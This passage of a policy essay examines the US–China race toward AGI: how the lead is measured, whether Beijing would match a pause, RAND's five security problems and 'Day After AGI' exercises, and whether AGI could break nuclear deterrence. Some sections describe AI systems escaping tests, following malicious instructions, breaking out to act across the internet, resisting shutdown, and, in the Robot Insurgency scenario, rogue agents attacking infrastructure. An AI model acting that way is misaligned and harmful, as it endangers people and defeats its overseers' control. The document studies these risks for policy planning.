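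Converting scores into months creates more disagreement. A common method is to count the months since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. A five-point gap might represent a few weeks if American scores are rising quickly, or a year if they are rising slowly. The method also misses models that companies have not released.

How a lab got its score also matters. Remler accuses Chinese developers of adversarial distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger American model without permission. A lab can catch up this way without the computing power it would need to make the same advance alone. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exported no advanced chips. The American lead looks much larger in computing power than in scores, where it is a matter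 of months. Computing power is probably the better guide to who will build AGI first, although it would mislead if the next big advance came from a new idea or from robotics.

Remler himself thinks asking who is ahead is the wrong way to measure the danger. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign without human help threatens Americans even if an American system is better at it. He argues that rankings make policymakers complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote, the department had published only three such assessments.

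His argument creates problems for both sides. His finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models supports hawks' view that Chinese AI is dangerous. But anyone can download many of these models, and the United States could not recall them by winning the race to AGI.

### Whether Beijing would match a pause

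The claim that Beijing would keep going resembles the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each country does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, so both continue, even though both would prefer that neither did. Sheehan told Thompson that this dynamic is real.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each government thinks it would gain by winning. If officials in both capitals came to believe that hastily built AGI had a serious chance of escaping everyone's control, each would prefer to pause as long as the other did. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. Verification would help a great deal in that case, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would still want to cheat unless it expected to be punished.

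Chinese officials have raised the risk of losing control of AI. China's internet regulator warned in the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, Mint reports. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Four days later, after meeting Xi, President Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails."

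None of this is an offer to slow down. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and China's own record of the meeting gives little detail about what the guardrails would be. In September, China dismissed American AI researchers' warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering," according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. That month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that put deepfakes and other threats to social stability first and did not mention extinction. Mint reports that engineers at the Chinese labs regard the apocalypse as something of a first-world problem and intend to catch up first.

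Remler is harsher about cooperation, calling those who propose working with Beijing on shared AI risks "willfully ignorant" of how the CCP uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. He cites Chinese rules that require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and that treat challenges to the social order as a safety risk. This shows that Beijing means more by safety than Americans do, but not that it would welcome an AI nobody could control. The party tolerates no rival centers of power, so it has an obvious reason not to want such an AI.

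The premise fits China's conduct so far, but China has been trying to catch up with a leader that has not paused. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. Such a follower might slow down if the leader did, because it would have less to copy. Hawks reply that the United States cannot count on this, especially if China gets more chips.

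### What a lead would buy

The claim that an American lead is safer rests partly on a judgment about governments and partly on a claim about time. Anthropic makes the judgment about governments, arguing that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic has a commercial interest in American leadership, but the argument does not depend on its endorsement.

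The obvious objection is that American companies have not shown that they can control their own systems. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* notes that American models have escaped their tests and attacked third parties, and questions why anyone should trust the United States with AGI. Hawks can answer that a free press and independent courts make such failures easier to expose and correct in the United States than in China. This favors the United States only if the failures are small enough to correct.

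Define the lead as the time China would need to match today's best American model, and suppose that both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the United States stops improving its models and works only on safety, it loses a month of lead each month. If it slows down without stopping, the lead lasts longer. At a fraction *f* of normal American speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *f*) months, so a six-month lead lasts a year at half speed.

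| What happens | Time for safety with a six-month lead | Time for safety with a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| The US stops and China keeps its pace | 6 months | 2 months |
| The US slows to half speed | 12 months, with half the effort on safety | 4 months, with half the effort on safety |
| The US stops but keeps one month in reserve | 5 months | 1 month |
| The US stops and China speeds up by half | 4 months | About 1.3 months |
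| The US stops, but its lead was two months smaller than it thought | 4 months | None |

The last row shows why the disagreement over the size of the lead matters. An error of two months is well within the range of current estimates. If the estimate were two months too high, a country with an estimated six-month lead would still have four months in which to pause. A country with an estimated two-month lead would have none, so its leaders would probably not dare to pause.

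How much the time would help depends on the problem. Brundage reports that, by 2025, outside testing of new frontier models took between a few days and a few weeks, so even two months would allow more thorough tests. Discovering that a system had dangerous aims and redesigning it could take far longer. Nobody knows how long, but if it took two years, neither lead would be enough.

The table treats each country as one actor, but the American lead belongs to several companies that compete with one another. If the leading company is six months ahead of China and one month ahead of its nearest American rival, it can slow down by only one month before that rival catches up. Brundage notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. The companies could use the whole six months only if the government made them slow down together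 or they agreed to do so themselves. The United States could also lose its lead at once if China stole an American model, and Brundage thinks frontier companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing one.

Faster progress would not necessarily give the leading country more time to make its AI systems safe. If AI began to automate AI research, the leader might pull far ahead in capability, but a rival six months behind would still reach that point six months later. The leader would have to make more powerful systems safe in the same six months, though it could use those systems to speed up the safety work or to hold its rival back.

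The hawks' best reply is to make the lead longer. The United States has tried to do this with chip controls since October 2022. One of the officials involved, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, according to Transformer, so concern about catastrophe and a wish to stay ahead of China have long gone together in Washington. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes work by Janet Egan and James Sanders, who think the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China threatens that lead. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but disputes the larger strategy. He thinks combining maximum acceleration with maximum denial could produce outcomes far worse than the threat.

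Even a long lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. The rest of the argument for racing makes that harder, because a president who believes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate, and that China will never slow down, has every reason to preserve the lead. Anyone who defends racing for the sake of safety should therefore say in advance what would make the United States slow down and who would have the authority to order it.

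### Kreps's case for a faster, more open race

Kreps also favors speed, though she doesn't argue that the United States must win. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone," when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are.

Kreps starts from the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis. A state that arms for its own protection can frighten a rival that cannot tell defense from preparation for attack. The rival arms in turn, and each begins to fear that waiting will leave it facing a stronger enemy. She thinks AI makes this worse because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in code, data and private computing clusters. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake.

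She also expects AGI itself to help. It could work as "cognitive infrastructure" that forecasts, for instance, the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a conflict would escalate through proxies. Governments and companies would keep their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and report their results. If Washington and Beijing both saw that a move would probably lead to escalation, they would be less likely to misread each other.

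Kreps's argument depends on transparency, meaning that rivals can see test results and the scale of training even if the models stay private. She admits that transparency creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and she expects China to be tempted to hide its progress. She proposes building transparency in small, verifiable steps, using signs such as energy consumption and computing power in use. She also concedes that governments might trust a flawed system too much and that its errors could compound during a crisis. She would have militaries test such systems early and agree on what to do when they fail.

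Her argument for speed is weaker than her argument for openness. If halving the dangerous period more than doubled the risk in each remaining year, the total risk would rise. Faster progress might well do this, because each side's information about the other would go out of date sooner. Her argument for speed also depends on her timeline. If AGI is 20 years away, doubling the pace removes ten years of uncertainty, but if Brundage is right and it is only a year or two away, doubling the pace removes a year at most.

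Her main historical example also gives her argument little support. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, but these all came after the atomic bomb existed. The uncertainty continued after the bomb arrived, and the superpowers reduced it over time, partly through satellites that let them count each other's missiles and a hotline between their leaders.

The RAND volume's editors suggest that the choice between Kreps and Brundage may depend on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, a faster race would undermine the transparency that Kreps's argument depends on. Either way, her argument does not support a secret crash program, because she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as a secret weapon for whoever develops it first.

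## RAND's treatment of AGI as five security problems

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper that divides the national security risks of AGI into five problems and considers them together. Arguments about racing often concentrate on one danger, such as losing to China or losing control of AI. The paper takes no side on whether the United States should race. Its framework is mainly useful for checking proposals, because a policy that helps with one problem can make another worse.

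Mitre presented the framework to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity in March 2025 (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). The Pentagon was starting work on a new National Defense Strategy, and he suggested using the five problems to judge how well the strategy prepared for AGI.

### The five problems

Mitre began by asking what the government would do if a leading AI lab announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans, "at the touch of a button." He didn't assign this example to any one of the five problems, and it is relevant to all of them.

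The first problem is a wonder weapon, a capability that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a system that finds and exploits holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses so well that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike," leaving the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. A million expert programmers might be able to build such a system.

Systemic shifts are changes in the balance of power caused by widespread use of AGI. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. AGI could change whether forces can hide from an enemy's sensors, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, and how much commanders should centralize control. A country could therefore build AGI first and still lose ground to a rival that reorganized its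 military faster.

The third problem is that AGI might help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction. Mitre imagines a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context for someone trying, for instance, to write virulent malware. He concedes that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, but he expects the practical barriers to fall too, partly because AI agents may be able to do some of the work themselves.

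Mitre's fourth problem is artificial entities, AI systems so independent that governments have to treat them as actors in their own right. His example is an AGI with advanced programming skills that "breaks out of the box" and operates across the internet. If its aims differed from what its designers intended, it could do harm without anyone ordering it to, and in the extreme case it would resist being turned off.

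The last problem, instability, can arise before anyone has built AGI, because it comes from how governments react to the prospect of AGI. The other four come from what AGI can do. Mitre argues that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is a month away from a wonder weapon has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

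In the video version of his testimony, Mitre asked the government to do three things: understand the current state of the technology, experiment with military uses of it, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. For the experiments, he wanted operators to have AI on suitable networks with enough computing power. All three would be useful whether or not Washington decided to race. But he also recommended looking for "pathways to a wonder weapon," which could alarm a rival who learned of it.

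### Why progress on one problem can worsen another

Mitre had spent more than a decade at the Pentagon, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. In June 2025 he told a Defense Department analysis program that progress on one of the five problems may undermine progress on others, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Finding the best answer to each problem separately is therefore not enough.

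Suppose Congress had to choose between a crash program to build AGI and an agreement with China to slow down. The table below scores each option by its effect on US security, with +1 for an improvement, −1 for harm, and 0 for effects that are unclear or roughly cancel out. The scores are illustrative and do not come from RAND. The slowdown has two columns because its effects depend heavily on whether China complies.

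| Problem | Crash program | Slowdown, China complies | Slowdown, China secretly cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Systemic shifts | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Empowered nonexperts | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Artificial entities | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Instability | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total, with equal weights | −2 | +3 | −3 |

The crash program helps with wonder weapons by making it more likely that the United States gets one first. It does little about systemic shifts because inventing AGI sooner does not prepare the military to use it. It worsens the other three problems because haste leaves less time to test models and secure them against theft, and because a visible bid for AGI gives China reason to fear being left behind.

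A slowdown has drawbacks for the United States even if China complies. The country is strongest in frontier research, so slowing the frontier would shift the competition toward adoption, where Colin Kahl and Mitre think it is weaker. Someone who expects the Pentagon to use the extra time well could reasonably change that −1 to +1.

The totals depend on the weight given to each problem. Let *w* be the weight of wonder weapons, with every other problem weighted at 1, and let *p* be the chance that China complies. The crash program then scores *w* − 3, and the slowdown scores (2*p* − 1)(*w* + 2) on average. With equal weights, the slowdown scores higher if the chance of compliance is above one in six. If wonder weapons have a weight of 5, it scores higher only if that chance is above about 64 percent.

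Two officials could therefore agree on every score in the table and still recommend opposite policies. To settle their disagreement, they would need to know how likely a wonder weapon is and how well they could verify an agreement. RAND's framework estimates neither, which is its main limitation as a guide to action. Later in 2025, Kreps and colleagues addressed some of these gaps, with chapters by James Fearon on first-mover dominance, Karl Mueller on the danger of provoking an attack, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on arms control.

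### Conflict, competition or cooperation with China

In August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino, also of RAND, published a paper on whether each problem pushes Washington and Beijing toward conflict, competition or cooperation. They think that the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieves AGI, but that AGI could also give both countries reasons to work together to reduce risk. They conclude that some cooperation would probably help both avoid outcomes neither wants. They expect cooperation to take deliberate diplomacy because the two governments are so suspicious of each other.

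Mitre's examples show why the two countries' reasons to cooperate might differ from one problem to the next. A terrorist with a homemade weapon or an AI that nobody controls could harm both countries, so each has some reason to help the other prevent it. But a country with a weapon capable of a splendid first cyber strike would gain from it and have little reason to share it. Systemic shifts seem most likely to produce ordinary competition, with each country trying to adopt AGI faster.

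Common interests may not be enough for cooperation, however. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game between the United States and China. In its simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, preemptive strikes, or repeated play makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish the other's cheating later. That threat is weaker if one breakthrough could end the game.

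Another RAND model weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks, including loss of control, misuse and great-power war. It suggests that incentives will continue to favor accelerating AGI development. Both models show how two governments could want a safer outcome and still fail to reach it, but the modelers have to assume how large the benefits and risks are.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

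RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants say what they would do in a simulated meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Predd and colleagues argue in their report on one scenario, Robot Insurgency, that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for Washington to settle most of its policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and want officials to think about those crises beforehand.

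A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 participants play members of the committee, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. They discuss what the crisis means, consider options prepared by their fictional staffs and recommend a course to the president. In a second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then look for the judgments that most influenced the discussion and the capabilities and plans that participants wished they had.

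#### Two Moonshots

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. The scenario assumes a Chinese crash program, which public evidence so far does not show.

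According to Predd and colleagues, participants had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind both China's timetable and the company's request. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself and to determine quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American labs. They also saw an opportunity to give the labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

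Participants disagreed mainly about which danger mattered more. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Participants' beliefs about AGI also affected how much they would risk crisis stability, since a lasting first-mover advantage would be worth more than a brief one. They still disagreed after hearing the same briefing, and their disagreement resembles the one over weights in the table above.

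In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues tried to bring the two camps together. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and that achieving this requires enough stability among rival powers. Each goal depends on the other. A hawk could accept this and still think that American superiority is the best source of stability, so the common ground may not extend to whether to race.

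#### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

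Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, including seven at the level of principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth run had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

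Attribution was the hardest problem. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Mistaking a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese one could start a war with China.

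For this reason, participants looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In every run they asked for a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, but they doubted that the government could do this without the companies that make and operate them.

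Once they knew about the rogue agents, participants in every run wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also considered cooperation with China vital and wanted to set up a back channel before a crisis so that both governments would be familiar with the threat. The White House announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026.

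Participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Participants in two runs also raised security and civil rights concerns about the government requiring shutdown switches in large numbers of networked products. In every run, at least some participants thought the country would have to keep developing AI during the crisis, because defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI.

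#### What the exercises can support

The participants' requests are better evidence than their predictions. If experienced officials cannot say which systems they would shut down or whom they would call, the government probably has a gap in its plans. Robot Insurgency is much weaker evidence of how likely a rogue AI is, because the researchers wrote one into the scenario. They also withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the participants' requests for better attribution are unsurprising.

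The exercises provide little evidence of how Beijing would behave, since everyone plays an American official. RAND chose many participants for their work on AI or national security, and a different group might have been less willing to accept the premise. The researchers also adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs, which makes the runs harder to compare. RAND says it needs more runs before it can judge which policies are best. It proposes next giving some groups the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they do better.

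### Planning without a forecast

Chorev and Predd make a broader case for this kind of preparation, noting that national security leaders rarely choose which problems they face. The September 11 attacks upset George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope for stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the trends behind such events but had not planned for the hardest forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could catch policymakers unprepared in the same way this decade, and that even people who doubt AGI is near should be ready to change their plans.

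Like Michael Kuiken, Chorev and Predd argue from the possibility of surprise, but they ask for much less than a crash program. They want contingency plans, and little effort is wasted if the surprise never comes. Mitre and Predd write that RAND treats AGI as technically credible because assuming otherwise could leave the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives." The argument's weakness is that it doesn't rank the contingencies, so an official with time to prepare for only one crisis would still have to estimate which was most likely or most damaging.

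Kahl and Mitre are more willing to set priorities. They claim that the United States is in five races with China, which implies that a government could fail by concentrating on AGI alone. In the economy, they think American companies excel at software but have fallen behind in manufacturing, where China leads the world in installing industrial robots and runs some factories without human workers. They propose tax credits and grants to bring AI into American industry, and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to it. Abroad, they want public financing to help developing countries build digital infrastructure and use American cloud computing, because China already offers them subsidized systems that are "good enough."

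Kahl and Mitre also suspect that being first may not be decisive, since frontier models are becoming more accessible. But easier access makes the nonexpert problem worse, because more people could misuse powerful models. They address this danger under their fifth race, the race to the bottom on safety, where they recommend crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China, starting with sharing information about AI incidents and good safety practices. Such cooperation is hard to sustain while each government tries to win the other four races.

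RAND (2026) returned to this idea in July, calling the five races a pentathlon. It warned that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem as autonomous agents spread. A country's gain from AI would then depend on how much benefit remains after the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country that adopted AI more slowly but had fewer accidents could gain more.

### Who pays for the work

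RAND funded Robot Insurgency, like the rest of its AGI initiative, from operating income and gifts. Predd and colleagues name six donors besides Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn: Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse.

Several of these donors, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, are known for funding work on catastrophic risks from AI. Even if donors have no say in the findings, as RAND maintains, their money can affect which questions researchers have time to study. Robot Insurgency says it emphasizes loss of control because the potential harm is so large, a choice that funders worried about catastrophe would probably support. However, Two Moonshots begins with a Chinese bid for AGI, and two of Mitre's five problems concern military and national power, so RAND's researchers also take the hawks' main worries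 seriously.

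## Whether the first state to reach AGI would dominate

The case for racing is strongest if the first country with AGI could dominate every rival. Several scholars of nuclear strategy doubt that it could, because a country that lost the race could still destroy the winner's cities.

### What counts as a decisive advantage

A decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival is a demanding standard. The leading state must be able to get its way on matters the rival would normally fight for, such as the rival's territory or the survival of its government. The rival must also be unable to respond with damage the leading state would find unacceptable.

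A temporary lead may never meet this standard. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on the 80,000 Hours podcast with former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani, compared how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. Suppose the leader needs two years to build a system that tracks a rival's missile launchers, and the rival needs one year to hide them again. If both start at the same time, the leader never gets an opening. If the leader needs only three months, it has nine months in which it could strike.

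Economic strength is not enough for dominance either. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia or North Korea on the issues they care about most.

Strategists also disagree about how much damage is unacceptable. Winter-Levy said that most academics see little point in destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, since the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation," which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Two analysts could therefore agree on what AGI would do to a rival's arsenal but disagree about whether that would be a decisive advantage.

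### Four routes to dominance

In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He and others have suggested four main ways this could let the leading state dominate.

**Cyberattack.** Superhuman hacking could cripple much of a rival's military. To disarm a nuclear power, the attack would have to stop launch orders from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command systems, but he thinks it might only delay retaliation. In that case, the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered.

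AI could combine sonar, satellite radar, magnetic readings and intercepted communications to locate nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers. It could also shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard to be sure of hitting a launcher.

**Missile defense.** Aschenbrenner expects "impenetrable" defenses. A weaker system might be enough if a first strike had already destroyed most of the rival's missiles.

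**Economic growth.** Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year and leave rivals far behind within a decade. If two economies started at the same size and grew at 30 percent and 5 percent a year, the faster one would be about 8.5 times as large after ten years. The United States already has a larger economic lead than that over Russia. Growth would probably matter most by paying for the weapons and sensors that the other routes require.

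Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes a further claim that AGI could manipulate a rival's political system. James Fearon, another contributor, finds it fanciful that AGI could make huge majorities agree on whatever its owner wanted. He expects propaganda produced with AGI to spread distrust and division instead.

### Fearon's defense of the nuclear revolution

Fearon, a political scientist, argues in his chapter that AGI would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. He starts with Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a country devastate its enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. Before 1945, a major power could have invaded a country as small and poor as North Korea if no ally protected it, but now even a much stronger country has to fear nuclear retaliation.

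Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. AGI could change this only if it made a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense possible.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. If a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it rises to about 90 percent, leaving almost a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. One surviving submarine could be enough to retaliate, since Winter-Levy says a submarine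 can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Even these odds depend on the attacker knowing how well its weapons will work. Fearon doubts it could know this, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. AGI might produce better simulations, but they would still rest on assumptions about the rival's secrets, and nobody could verify their forecasts beforehand.

The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, and physically separating its command systems from outside networks (air-gapping). In a footnote, Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being detected at sea could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Lalwani pointed out that some defenses are very simple, such as netting over roads, which a country without AGI could put up to stop satellites from seeing which vehicles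 are missile launchers.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defense would be harder still. Missiles that change course in flight are difficult to intercept, and decoys can overwhelm the system. A country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would bypass missile defenses. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

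Fearon compares some debates about AGI to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone proposes an air gap, someone else replies that AGI will brainwash the people on the other side. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to effective mind control. But he argues that if AGI could do literally anything, racing to get it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

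His argument is stronger on the conquest of nuclear powers than on other conflicts. He accepts that AGI could help a country seize territory from a nonnuclear opponent, or less important territory from a nuclear one. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks that if only one side could block its rival's hacking and disable its rival's command systems, this could greatly help its conventional forces for a time, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

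### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reach a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), which Lawfare first published and the Institute for Law and AI reposted. They argue that nuclear deterrence remains the most important element of the AGI race whether or not AGI can break it.

If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. The losing country could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would struggle to protect interests for which it would not risk nuclear war. If China won, the United States would lose its ability to police the globe. For example, it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib expect that an AGI superpower could win proxy wars much more easily and might therefore start more of them.

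If AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, some analysts expect danger no matter who wins the race, because countries would take desperate steps to keep their ability to retaliate. The United States might let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent one. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. A weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which missile defenses could not stop. All of these measures would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

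A hawk could accept that this second outcome is terrible for everyone and still prefer that the United States reach AGI first, because if one country will be able to disarm the others, Americans have reason to want it to be theirs. Goldstein and Salib's answer depends on rivals having time to react. The faster AGI can disable an arsenal, the weaker that answer becomes and the greater the advantage of being first.

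According to Goldstein and Salib, Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could use advanced sensors to find nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right but are unsure, partly because the weapons and their delivery systems are relatively simple and not networked. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses a similar plan, in which miniature drones would set off small explosions to block missile launches. Such an attack would be unlikely to succeed completely, and dozens of warheads might survive.

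### How AGI could erode deterrence

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the best reply to Fearon in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that disarming strikes have been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible, and he thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

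He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender. The country with better AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space and enough satellites and underwater drones to follow the rival's submarines.

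Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cost reduction, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and only match the attacker's cost. The $100,000 interceptor in his example would require a hundredfold reduction. Decoys would make the cost ratio worse for the defender again because, as Winter-Levy notes, they are often much cheaper than interceptors.

Even the tenfold saving is uncertain. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research, development, sales and administration made up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI made all that work free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and components. Pimpale thinks this is possible because much of a component's price also pays for engineering and testing. For example, a star tracker, the sensor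 a satellite uses to determine which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, while its parts may cost only a few thousand.

Pimpale also thinks AI could weaken the political barrier to a first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and produce little or no fallout. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, a toll he considers within the range of wars that nations are willing to start. This challenges Fearon's argument, which relies partly on leaders finding few circumstances in which a first strike would be worthwhile. But a lower death toll wouldn't help an attacker who is unsure whether the rival can retaliate.

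Rivals would also respond while the leader was building all this. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects AI to help the side hiding its weapons as well as the side looking for them. Underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and fake images could corrupt a satellite feed. He thinks any decisive lead in this contest may be brief and hard to assess. Pimpale counters that a poorer or less advanced rival might be unable to afford enough countermeasures.

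Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will break deterrence, but they agree that very fast progress could change that assessment. Winter-Levy thinks rivals would notice if the leading state filled the ocean with sensors or built a vast missile defense, but might not notice if it developed better software for analyzing the intelligence it already collects. A sudden improvement in that software could expose mobile launchers before their owner knew to move them differently. The United States had a similar advantage over Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, though never enough for a disarming strike.

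### Using AGI well

Even if AGI is militarily useful, its owner still has to put it to use. Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation suggests that this matters more than getting the technology first.

Fearon explains why adoption takes time. If AGI designed an excellent drone swarm, a country would still have to build factories, set up production and decide which existing programs to cut. Its military would then have to train people and change how it fights. Each step involves many decisions by people with different interests, and intelligence alone cannot settle those conflicts. Fearon therefore thinks AGI's most important military effect may be to give an advantage to whichever country uses it to make its defense industry much more efficient.

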